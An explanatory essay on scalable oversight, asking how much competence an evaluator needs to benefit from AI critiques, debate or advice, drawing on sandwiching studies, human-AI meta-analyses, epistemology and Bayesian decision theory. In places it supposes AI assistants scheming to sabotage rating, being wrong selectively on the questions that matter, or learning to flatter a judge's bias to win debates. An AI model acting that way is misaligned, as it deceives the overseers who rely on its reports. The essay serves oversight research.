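# The minimum competence an evaluator needs to benefit from assistance in oversight

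## What does it mean for an evaluator to be too weak to be helped?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The supervisor, called an evaluator or judge, is a person or AI model that must decide whether a piece of work is right, often without being able to produce such work alone. Most proposals give the evaluator an assistant, another AI system that supplies critiques, explanations, advice or arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, but if a second AI points out a possible flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

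The scheme depends on that last decision. A reader who cannot follow legal language might be unable to tell whether anything is wrong with the same lines, and could only take the second AI's word for it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested as an intuition that debate, one kind of assistance, would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it. Whether such a threshold exists depends a good deal on what one means by help and ability.

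### Forms of assistance, and why developers want them

Developers need many decisions from evaluators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the raters' preferences, and its predictions serve as the chatbot's reward in further training. An answer that only looks right to the rater gets the same reward as one that is right. Developers also use raters' verdicts to test models and to monitor them in use, and AI models now do some of the rating. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that accepting a bad answer does more harm in training than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive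 Proof* (2026) points out that outside the laboratory, the evaluator is often a single person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

The forms of help differ mainly in how much work they leave to the evaluator. A critique points out a flaw, such as an input on which a program fails, and the evaluator has to check it. An explanation gives reasons for an answer. Advice can be just a verdict, sometimes with a confidence score. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing positions and the judge picks a winner. In a consultancy, a single system argues for one answer. Researchers often assign that answer, so that the system must defend a false one about half the time. In open consultancy, the system chooses its answer.

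Irving and Askell give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the matter without having thought about passports before the debate.

Assistants in practice combine these forms of help. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking assistant whose output included search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning about each claim, a verdict, and a confidence score. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of raters, which makes their study unusually useful for learning what each kind of help does.

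### Sandwiching

When nobody can recognise a right answer, researchers can't score an evaluator's judgments to find out whether help works. To get around this, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that researchers pick a task at which an AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups.

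In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model, using whatever technique the researchers are testing, until they are convinced that it performs the task reliably. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written. Experts then grade the result. In Cotra's medical example, people without clinical training would try to get sound advice from a language model that has learned from both good research and a great deal of nonsense. They would have no access to clinicians or medical literature, and doctors would grade the advice afterwards. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human expert, except that experts can find their mistakes. Bowman and colleagues ask the non-experts for both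 right answers and "justified confidence", meaning good grounds for thinking that they have succeeded.

The design works only if the non-experts are weaker than the model. In a proof-of-concept trial, Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants, both of whom had beaten the model without assistance. They acknowledged that this made it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help people.

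Sandwiching also stops working once a model surpasses the best experts, because nobody can grade the results. Cotra bets that techniques that have helped people at several skill levels, in several fields, have a good chance of still working slightly beyond the level of the best experts. One commenter on Cotra's post was less hopeful and compared the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve, and the lawyer knows the law. Although people have had centuries to perfect this arrangement, the commenter would still expect an owner who knew contract law to end up with a much better contract.

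The results are also harder to interpret because the model starts out better than the non-experts, who can close part of the gap to the experts simply by copying it.

### Three minimums

To see whether an evaluator has done more than copy, one needs two reference points. Unaided accuracy is how often the evaluator is right without any assistance. The deference baseline is the accuracy an evaluator would reach by accepting the assistant's answer every time, which is just the assistant's own accuracy. "Too weak to be helped" can then mean falling short of any of these:

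- the minimum for no harm, the competence below which assistance makes the evaluator less accurate than when unaided;
- the minimum for gain, the competence an evaluator needs for assistance to raise accuracy above the unaided level;
- the minimum for added value, the competence an assisted evaluator needs to do better than the deference baseline.

Suppose an evaluator answers 100 yes-or-no questions. Alone, the evaluator gets 60 right, somewhat better than chance, and the assistant alone gets 80. With the assistant's advice, the evaluator gets 78. Researchers who looked only at the 18-point gain would call the assistance a success, even though the evaluator would have scored 2 points more by copying the assistant's answers without reading the questions. The evaluator therefore meets the minimum for gain but not the minimum for added value.

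Real experiments show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's predictions, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly and the AI 87.7%. Assisted raters did better than unaided ones, but they were not more accurate than the AI when they rated every sentence themselves.

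This also holds on average. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people without it, an improvement they call "human augmentation". But people with AI scored 0.23 below whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, so on average there was no "human-AI synergy", which means doing better than both. (Synergy amounts to added value whenever the AI is the stronger of the two.) Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies, and got 0.53 above and 0.35 below. That shortfall comes from a small subset of the data, because only 171 of 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone. In the rest, more than nine in ten, the experimenters reported a gain or a loss but left no way to tell whether the people had added anything. The tasks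 also range well beyond checking AI work.

An evaluator needs less competence to avoid being harmed by assistance than to benefit from it. Some of Jain and colleagues' raters saw two opposed AI arguments, and others saw only raw search results. Both groups scored about the same as raters with no help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the material, in which case it could neither harm nor help them.

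An evaluator can also add value and be harmed by assistance at the same time. An evaluator who scores 85 alone might score 80 with advice from an assistant that scores 70. That is ten points above the deference baseline but five points below what the evaluator scores alone.

### What "competence" can mean

So far competence has meant little more than unaided accuracy, which turns out to be a poor guide to whether an evaluator can be helped. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had less capable models judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Before reading the debate, GPT-5.2 picked the right statement 84.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 85.3% of the time. After reading it, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4% and Sonnet 4 fell to 79%. The fall narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance,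 so it may be due to chance. If it is real, prior knowledge of the questions does not explain the difference between the two judges.

"Competence" in an evaluator can mean skill at the task, the ability to tell good advice from bad, or the habit of checking advice before relying on it, and an evaluator can have one of these without the others. Suppose a critic reports that a program crashes when given an empty list. Many people who could not have written the program can trace that one case and work out whether the critic is right. An evaluator who is able to do this may still copy the critic's remark into the verdict without checking it.

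Irving and Askell stress that a judge's ability is not the same as knowledge. Expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but skill at weighing arguments might. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule an AI's advice on it. In a counterpart to the hotel-review experiment, people classified images of birds, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same 73% accuracy. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, well above either by itself. Birds and hotel reviews differ in many other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is only a guess.

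The habit of checking is the easiest of these to overlook. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, with and without a critic. In two of the five pairings of models, the rate at which judges checked the solutions for themselves fell by tens of percentage points when the transcript included a critic's remarks. These judges instead summarised the critic's disagreement as though it were testimony. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so we can't tell from this experiment how much harm the reduced checking did by itself.

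### Too weak compared with what?

An absolute minimum would be a level of competence that is the same for every assistant and every question, perhaps the ability to follow a single step of an argument or to read the language of the text. A relative minimum varies with the assistant or the question. The minimum for added value is relative by definition. If an assistant that gets 80 questions right is replaced by one that gets 95 right, an evaluator who used to improve the results may now only make them worse.

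A weak evaluator also has more to gain from a strong assistant but less to contribute. In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, when the AI was stronger than the people, its help raised their scores by 0.74 standard deviations, but they still scored 0.54 below the AI alone. When the people were stronger, the combination beat both parties by 0.46.

Whether an evaluator is too weak also depends on how difficult the question is. Irving and Askell warned that their threshold might vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would fall below it on many of them. The fact-checking study shows such variation within a single set of sentences. The AI was clearly more accurate than the raters on the whole set, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore gave people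 those 280 sentences, with the AI's evidence but not its verdict, and let the AI decide the rest. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, so the raters improved the result on a well-chosen part of the set even though they could add nothing across the whole of it.

More competence does not always make help safer, although the word "minimum" implies that it does. By a later round of the same study, the raters had had practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence had not significantly improved their accuracy in the earlier round. Now it made them significantly less accurate, because they had more accuracy to lose by following the AI.

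### Accuracy gained by trust

On a yes-or-no question, an evaluator scores a point by either accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so the 78 points in the example could come from very different mixtures of the two. The last column below shows the result if the assistant got 60 questions right instead of 80, while each evaluator still accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice at the same rates as before.

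| The evaluator's conduct | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Score | Score with the worse assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts nearly everything | 78 | 0 | 78 | 58.5 |
| Catches half the errors | 68 | 10 | 78 | 71 |
| Catches every error, but rejects much good advice | 58 | 20 | 78 | 83.5 |

The trusting evaluator shows almost pure over-reliance, accepting advice when it is wrong. The most suspicious one shows under-reliance, rejecting advice when it is right. With the original assistant, the two get the same score. How much of either fault is tolerable depends on how often the assistant is right. With the worse assistant, the trusting evaluator scores below the 60 they would have scored working alone, and nothing in their experience of the task warns them of this.

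It is reasonable to defer to an assistant whose reliability someone has established by other means, as patients do with laboratory tests. But in the example, the experimenter knows that the assistant gets 80 answers right only because the experimenter has the answer key. An overseer has no answer key, and the assistant may be a copy of the system being examined. Jain and colleagues also warn that more capable models may learn to scheme and sabotage the rating process, which is one of their reasons for not fully trusting AI raters. An assistant could then be right on 80 ordinary questions and wrong on the 20 that matter. Shah and colleagues worry that raters who are "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation will come to defer every time. Such a rater would pass all 20 errors into the training data, where the developers would record them as human judgments.

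## Why expect a minimum at all?

The main reason to expect a minimum is an argument about recognising expertise that is much older than AI:

1. To use advice, a person has to tell good advice from bad.
2. Telling them apart takes some of the skill that the task itself takes.
3. So a person who lacks that skill cannot use the advice.

An evaluator who can't judge answers also can't use them to tell a good assistant from a worse one. The first premise may still look false, since an evaluator can match a good assistant's accuracy just by copying its answers. But the evaluator must first choose which assistant to copy, and that choice raises the same difficulty.

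People mostly dispute the second premise, and the argument's importance depends on how much skill "some" means. If recognising good work took all the skill needed to produce it, nobody could supervise a system more capable than themselves. If it took only the ability to follow one short inference at a time, the argument would still be valid, but the minimum would exclude hardly anyone and so be too low to matter.

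### Recognising skill takes skill

Plato's *Charmides* contains the extreme version, in which recognizing a skill requires having all of it. Critias suggests that temperance is a "science of science", the knowledge of what oneself and other people know and don't know. Socrates asks whether somebody with only this knowledge could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The examiner would have to check whether the doctor speaks truly about health and disease and treats patients correctly. Socrates argues that both checks require knowing medicine, so only a doctor can test a doctor. In W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation, a person can pick out only "one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

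Socrates attacks the idea of a general skill at judging knowledge, separate from every subject. AI developers would very much like their judges to have such a skill. Socrates allows that it could add to knowledge of a subject but not replace it. He suggests that someone with both this skill and medical training might examine other doctors more surely than someone with medical training alone.

Psychologists have since measured how closely the two abilities go together. In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. For each question, the students decided whether part of a sentence was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. The weakest quarter got 9.2 questions right on average but thought they had got 12.9. They ranked around the 10th percentile but put themselves at the 61st.

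A few weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited the weakest and strongest quarters back and gave each student five other students' tests to mark. The strong students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. Over the five tests, the weak students' marks were off by a total of 17.4 questions, and the strong students' by 9.2. Everyone then reviewed their own test and re-estimated their rank. The strong students moved themselves up from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their true position at the 89th. The weak students had seen mostly better answers than their own, but they still moved themselves up from the 61st percentile to the 65th, a change small enough to be chance. Kruger and Dunning call this a "dual burden", because the lack of skill that causes people's mistakes also keeps them from noticing the mistakes.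 An evaluator who is too weak to judge may therefore not know to step aside.

The marking results support the second premise, but marking accuracy seems to rise gradually with competence rather than jump at a threshold. A correlation of 0.37 is low, but it suggests that even the weakest quarter could tell better tests from worse ones to some extent. Recognizing a right answer was also hardly easier than producing one, because marking a multiple-choice answer requires knowing which option is right, as taking the test does. The markers were not given an explanation of the rule, which an assistant might provide.

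According to an article in *Scientific American*, asking people to rank themselves against their peers grossly exaggerates how much low scorers overestimate themselves. In the grammar study, the weakest students overestimated their rank by about 50 percentile points but their score by fewer than 4 questions out of 20. This objection doesn't affect the marking results, where Kruger and Dunning compared the marks students gave with the actual scores.

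### Fields with no outside test

Socrates leaves out whether patients get better, which they can often see without knowing any medicine. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen (2018) considers what happens in fields that have no such outward sign. Anyone can test a self-described expert axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing at a target. People who don't understand aeronautical engineering can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them a reason to trust the profession and its licences. Particle physics has no such test, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither a visible test nor a link to another field that has one. Only experts can identify the experts in such a field. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics among the most likely examples.

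Some fields come close to being islands. The philosopher Elijah Millgram attributes the mortgage crash partly to how hard it was for outsiders to check high-end finance. There was a test of the experts' work, but its result came too late. Nguyen suggests calling such fields "cognitive swamps". Some of the work people want from AI may belong there too. While users can see when a program crashes, a flaw in a long-term economic plan could take decades to show.

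On an island, the recognition argument seems to rule out any benefit from experts. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral expertise is of no use to anyone, because people who need an expert can't identify one, and people who can identify one don't need the advice. Nguyen replies that Cholbi considers only complete novices and complete experts, whereas most people who want advice are somewhere in between. In one of Nguyen's examples, an academic advisor keeps challenging someone's views with new arguments. That person thinks the arguments over and usually finds them better than their own reasons. Since the better arguments keep coming from the advisor, the person can conclude that the advisor knows more. A judge in a debate likewise has to recognise the quality of arguments they didn't come up with themselves.

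Partial skill can also lead people further astray. On an island, people choose advisers using their own judgment, so those with roughly sound moral judgment tend to find advisers who improve it, while enraged racists pick more fanatical racists. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or malice. A person can check advice conscientiously and still go wrong because their judgment is faulty. Outside help corrects people's errors only if their abilities are already more right than wrong. If so, islands have a minimum competence below which an evaluator would do better without advice.

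### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

Someone with no medical knowledge might still identify the real doctor from evidence other than the medicine. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other, without gaining expertise.

Goldman thinks the best evidence may be the experts' track records. Only experts can assess some statements today, but anybody can assess them later. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. For now only an astronomer can tell whether it is true, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. A novice who sees somebody get such things right repeatedly can infer that this person knows something the novice doesn't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when a question, such as which medicine will cure an illness, has thousands of possible answers.

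The novice can also watch the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't assess any of the answers. But Goldman warns that coaching can make a speaker seem quick and well informed. The novice can also consider the experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

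Agreement among experts is harder to use than one might think. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. By the rules of probability, the novice should multiply the odds of H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

where X and Y stand for each expert's believing H. The first fraction is the weight of X's opinion and the second is what Y's opinion adds to it. If Y follows X blindly, Y will believe H whenever X does, whether or not H is true. The second fraction is then 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. If each expert would believe H 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, two independent experts multiply the odds by four, but one expert with a thousand disciples only doubles them. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the general principle behind this reasoning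 is not always true and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, though Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea.

Goldman calls the outcome "decidedly mixed". For example, a juror can't look up the expert witnesses' track records. Some of this evidence is even weaker with AI assistants. Ten copies of one model that agree are more like one expert with nine disciples than ten independent experts. Both systems in a debate have the same interest in winning, so that interest gives the judge no reason to discount one more than the other. A good track record doesn't show which answers an assistant gets wrong. To find those, the evaluator needs evidence that varies by question, such as how well each side argues or whether an independent assistant disagrees.

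### Is checking easier than solving?

A novice faced with conflicting experts can assess either the experts or the question itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) notes that Goldman and later philosophers chose to assess the experts because the question looked hopeless for a novice. But a novice may be able to assess the question if checking an answer takes much less skill than finding one.

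A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. Suppose someone proposes to connect four towns with cables A–B at a cost of 3, B–C at 6 and C–D at 2, for a total of 11. A critic objects that a cable from A to C would cost only 4. The evaluator can see that the critic is right without knowing any theory. In the proposal, A is connected to C through B, using the cable that costs 6. Replacing that cable with the cheaper one keeps every town connected and lowers the total to 9.

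Confirming that a network is the cheapest possible takes more work. For each unused cable, the evaluator has to check that no cable on the existing route between its two ends costs more than it does. With 1,000 towns there are 498,501 unused cables to check, though checking each one takes no cleverness. The evaluator also has to know, or take on trust, that passing this test is enough. Rejecting an answer can require much less of the evaluator, because one valid objection is enough, so a critique can help someone who could never have verified the whole answer.

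For years, computer scientists also knew faster ways to check these networks than to construct them. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* (2002) describes the position at the time. Computer scientists could check a network in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the number of possible connections. A linear-time method for constructing one also existed, but it relied on random choices, and nobody knew whether a method that just compared costs could do without them. Khanna, Putterman and Song settled the question in November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

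The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", quotes three people on how they solved a problem that had been open for decades. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", a model called 6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. They could check a solution to the problem once they had one. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) deals with a related problem. Its authors similarly developed the underlying ideas in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and then verified the results themselves.

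But all of these checkers were experts. Their success is good evidence that checking can take less skill than discovery, not of how little skill a checker needs. Khanna, Putterman and Song could even simplify the proof, which usually takes a better grasp of it than checking does. A layperson would be more like Nguyen, who admits that a non-expert can't tell a good proof in number theory from "mechanically generated garbage". The layperson could still go through the unused cables to test any network that the new algorithm produced. But no number of successful tests would prove that the algorithm always works, or that it always runs in linear time.

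Checking used to be faster than construction without random choices, but with the new algorithm both take linear time. At least part of that gap existed because no one had yet discovered a faster way to construct a solution, so checking may not stay easier than solving by the same margin. AI researchers measure this margin for their models as the generator-verifier gap, and complexity theorists have proved how weak a verifier can be under idealised rules.

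### Are people good enough judges?

Irving and Askell compare debate between AI systems to an amplifier that makes good judges better and bad ones worse. They don't try to settle by argument whether people are good enough to judge these debates. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know which facts to check will benefit from an honest debater who points to the right ones. So will a biased judge who is willing to change their mind once somebody exposes the bias. If the judge would rather hear the bias confirmed, a system that learns to win debates will learn to confirm it. Two judges with the same knowledge and bias could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on how they react to correction.

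Irving and Askell had tried a few informal debates with people in place of the AI systems. In one game, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge did not. The debaters could lie about everything except the single pixel each could show the judge at the end. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas, until one pixel was enough to expose the lie. They are wary of this result, partly because people find it hard to make up details quickly, and an AI system may not.

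They also held debates between experts about theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson who was present throughout believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could interrupt, and asked what a quantum computer was, what the problem was, and what the symbols in the answers meant. The argument eventually came down to whether the squares of two numbers added up to one. Every judge picked the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript. These debates were among people at OpenAI, and Irving and Askell offer them as illustrations, not data. Still, they suggest that a judge who notices what they don't understand and can ask about it doesn't need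 much of a field's vocabulary.

If judging is a general skill, we should be able to find people who are unusually good at it. Irving and Askell hope to find "superjudges", like the superforecasters in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, who were amateurs but predicted world events better than many professionals for years. In the same project, a short training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy a year or more later. This is some evidence against Socrates, although forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, and judges of advanced AI often won't. Irving and Askell say they will have little confidence in debate on questions nobody can check if judges who do well in one field do badly in others.

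Irving and Askell propose testing judges with debates between people on questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The debaters need to be good at lying as well as at telling the truth, because a judge who sees through an amateur may still fall for an expert. Irving and Askell would therefore train the debaters before testing the judges. Experimenters who skip the training are likely to underestimate the minimum competence a judge needs.

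## When does advice help a judge, and when can it hurt?

If people without a skill can't tell good advice from bad, advice should mislead them fairly often. This is compatible with a theorem in decision theory, which says that someone who handles probabilities perfectly never expects to do worse by receiving free information, however little they know about the subject. Handling probabilities perfectly includes knowing how far to trust the adviser.

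### Free information never hurts an ideal judge

The ideal judge is a Bayesian, someone who gives every possibility a probability, revises those probabilities correctly on learning something new, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility. (Expected utility is the value of a decision averaged over the possibilities, with likelier ones counting for more.) The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of the theorem in 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through step by step. In compact notation, Good proved that

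$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d)\mid I]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d)]$$

where U(d) is the utility of decision d and I is the information. On the right, the judge chooses a decision now. On the left, the judge waits for the information and then chooses whatever looks best in the light of it, and the outer average runs over everything the information might turn out to be. The left side can't be smaller, because a judge who has the information can still make the decision they would have made without it. It is larger if there is any chance that the information will change the judge's mind.

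Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right, and an assistant's verdicts on such answers are correct 90% of the time. The probability that the answer is right and the assistant approves it is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the probability that it is wrong and the assistant approves it is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the judge should accept after an approval. The probability of a correct objection is 0.36 and of a mistaken one 0.06, so the judge should reject after an objection. Following the advice raises the judge's expected accuracy from 60% to 90%. If the assistant were correct only 55% of the time, the answer would still be more likely right than wrong after an objection (0.27 against 0.22). The judge would accept it either way and stay at 60%, so the advice would neither help nor hurt.

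Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, had already studied the more general problem of when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that every Bayesian does at least as well with the first source exactly when adding random noise to the first could produce the second. A judge who has an opinion and some advice can always ignore the advice, so the two together are never worse than the opinion alone.

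An ideal Bayesian judge thus needs no minimum competence to avoid being harmed by advice, and no skill at the task to benefit from it. A judge who knows nothing about the questions and would otherwise guess can reach 90% accuracy by accepting every verdict the assistant gives, provided they know that the assistant is 90% reliable.

That proviso matters because the theorem concerns what the judge *expects*. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, whose work Torsell studies, gave two versions of the argument in 1931, both about a person placing a series of bets. In one, the bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen, and a bettor with more evidence really does win at least as much as one with less. In the other, the probabilities may be mistaken, and the bettor only expects to win at least as much. The second version describes a judge who believes an assistant is 90% reliable when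 it is right half the time. This judge expects their accuracy to rise from 60% to 90%, but it falls to 50%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for squared error and several similar measures, the actual benefit of an AI's advice equals the benefit an ideal Bayesian would get from it, minus a penalty for how far the person's decisions depart from the ideal ones. The ideal Bayesian's benefit is never negative, so advice does harm only when the penalty is larger than that benefit.

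Good's theorem also has conditions. Getting and using the information must take no money, time or effort, so advice that takes hours to read doesn't qualify. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the judge's choices also must not change how likely the various possibilities are. In strategic situations they can, and then more information may leave a person worse off. An assistant that learns from its judge's verdicts could create such a situation, since a judge who accepts everything may make wrong advice more common.

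Even people who know an assistant's reliability don't use it as a Bayesian would. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces, asked how likely each person was to be over 21, and let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. If the recommendation is fresh evidence, it should move unsure people most. When an AI that is right 75% of the time says someone is not over 21, a participant who was 50% sure that the person was over 21 should drop to 25%, but one who was 95% sure should drop only to 86%. Participants instead moved further when the AI contradicted a belief they were almost certain of. That could be sensible for people who know they are often too sure of themselves. But the pattern was the same whether or not the experimenters had told them how accurate the AI was.

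### How good a judge has to be to add value

A judge does better than copying the assistant only if it rejects some advice and most of those rejections are correct. For yes-or-no questions, the exact condition takes a few lines to derive.

Let the assistant be right with probability *a*. The judge rejects right advice at rate *f* (for false alarms) and wrong advice at rate *s* (for spotted errors). Adding the right advice accepted to the wrong advice rejected gives

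$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)s = a + (1-a)s - af$$

The deference baseline is *a*. The judge beats it if the errors they catch, (1 − *a*)*s*, outnumber the right answers they throw out, *af*. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The left side is the rejection ratio, and the right side is the odds that the assistant is right. The table shows how assistants of different quality affect a judge who rejects 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, a ratio of 4.

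| Assistant's accuracy | Rejection ratio needed | Judge's accuracy with advice | Change from the deference baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 70% | +10 points |
| 75% | 3 | 77.5% | +2.5 points |
| 80% | 4 | 80% | none |
| 95% | 19 | 87.5% | −7.5 points |
| 99% | 99 | 89.5% | −9.5 points |

The judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well in every row. But of 1,000 answers from the 95% assistant, only 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The judge rejects 20 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones, so fewer than one in five of its 115 rejections are justified. With the 75% assistant, 100 of its 175 rejections are justified. The minimum competence a judge needs to add value therefore rises as the assistant improves, and it rises steeply as the assistant nears perfect accuracy. This problem is easy to miss because the judge's own results keep improving as the assistant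 does.

In practice, *s* and *f* will probably change as the assistant improves. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *s*, and people may learn to reject its advice less often, which would lower *f*.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which laypeople decided whether to approve 12 loan applications with advice from an AI that was right on eight of them. To match the AI's accuracy, they had to override wrong advice at twice the rate they overrode right advice. They overrode 35.1% of the wrong advice and 18.4% of the right advice, a ratio of 1.9, and scored 66.1% against the AI's 66.7%. Jakubik and colleagues also show that one learns little about people's accuracy from how often they follow an AI. Somebody who follows this one two-thirds of the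 time could score anything from 33.3%, by overriding it only when it is right, to 100%, by overriding it only when it is wrong.

In a larger collection of data, people also seem to fall short, on average, of the rejection ratio they need. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and contradicted the person, who changed their mind only 34% of the time. In another 13, the AI was wrong and contradicted the person, who held firm 80% of the time. Compared with copying the AI, people therefore lost about 14 correct answers in every 100 by rejecting its advice when it was right, and gained about 10 by rejecting it when it was wrong. Their rejection ratio was roughly 2.5, but they needed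 about 3.3 to do as well as copying the AI. This is a rough estimate from averages, and it assumes that nobody who already agreed with the AI switched away from its answer.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's verdict, and a second person breaks the tie if the AI and the first person disagree. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, in every 100 answers the procedure loses about six that the AI got right and corrects about six that it got wrong, which is as good as copying the AI and better than advising people. The tiebreakers caught far fewer errors than the people who received advice, but also rejected far fewer right answers. They need skill at the task rather than skill at judging advice. In a further comparison, with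 AIs that explained their advice, the procedure did worse only on fake hotel reviews, which people could hardly tell from real ones.

### Could a weak judge just reject less?

The judge in the table rejects the 95% assistant's advice too readily, and so does worse than the assistant would alone. Berger and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their willingness to take advice at all. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar division, comparing people with a Bayesian who has the same information.

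In the standard model, the judge finds each answer suspicious to some degree and rejects those above a cut-off. Suspicion follows a bell curve for right answers and another, centered somewhat higher, for wrong ones. For a judge who rejects 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the two curves are about one standard deviation apart. With the 95% assistant, this judge's best cut-off is much higher. It would reject about 0.04% of right answers and 0.9% of wrong ones, making a wrong answer about 26 times as likely to be rejected as a right one. In 100,000 answers, the judge would catch about 47 errors and reject about 35 right answers, a net gain of 12.

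So in this model even slight discernment lets a judge add something, though below some level the gain is too small to matter. The exact numbers depend on the extreme tails of the bell curves, and real suspicions may not follow the curves that far out. A judge with little discernment gets even this small gain only by knowing how unreliable their suspicions are and keeping quiet about nearly all of them. A judge who knows this is close to the ideal Bayesian, who can always fall back on accepting everything.

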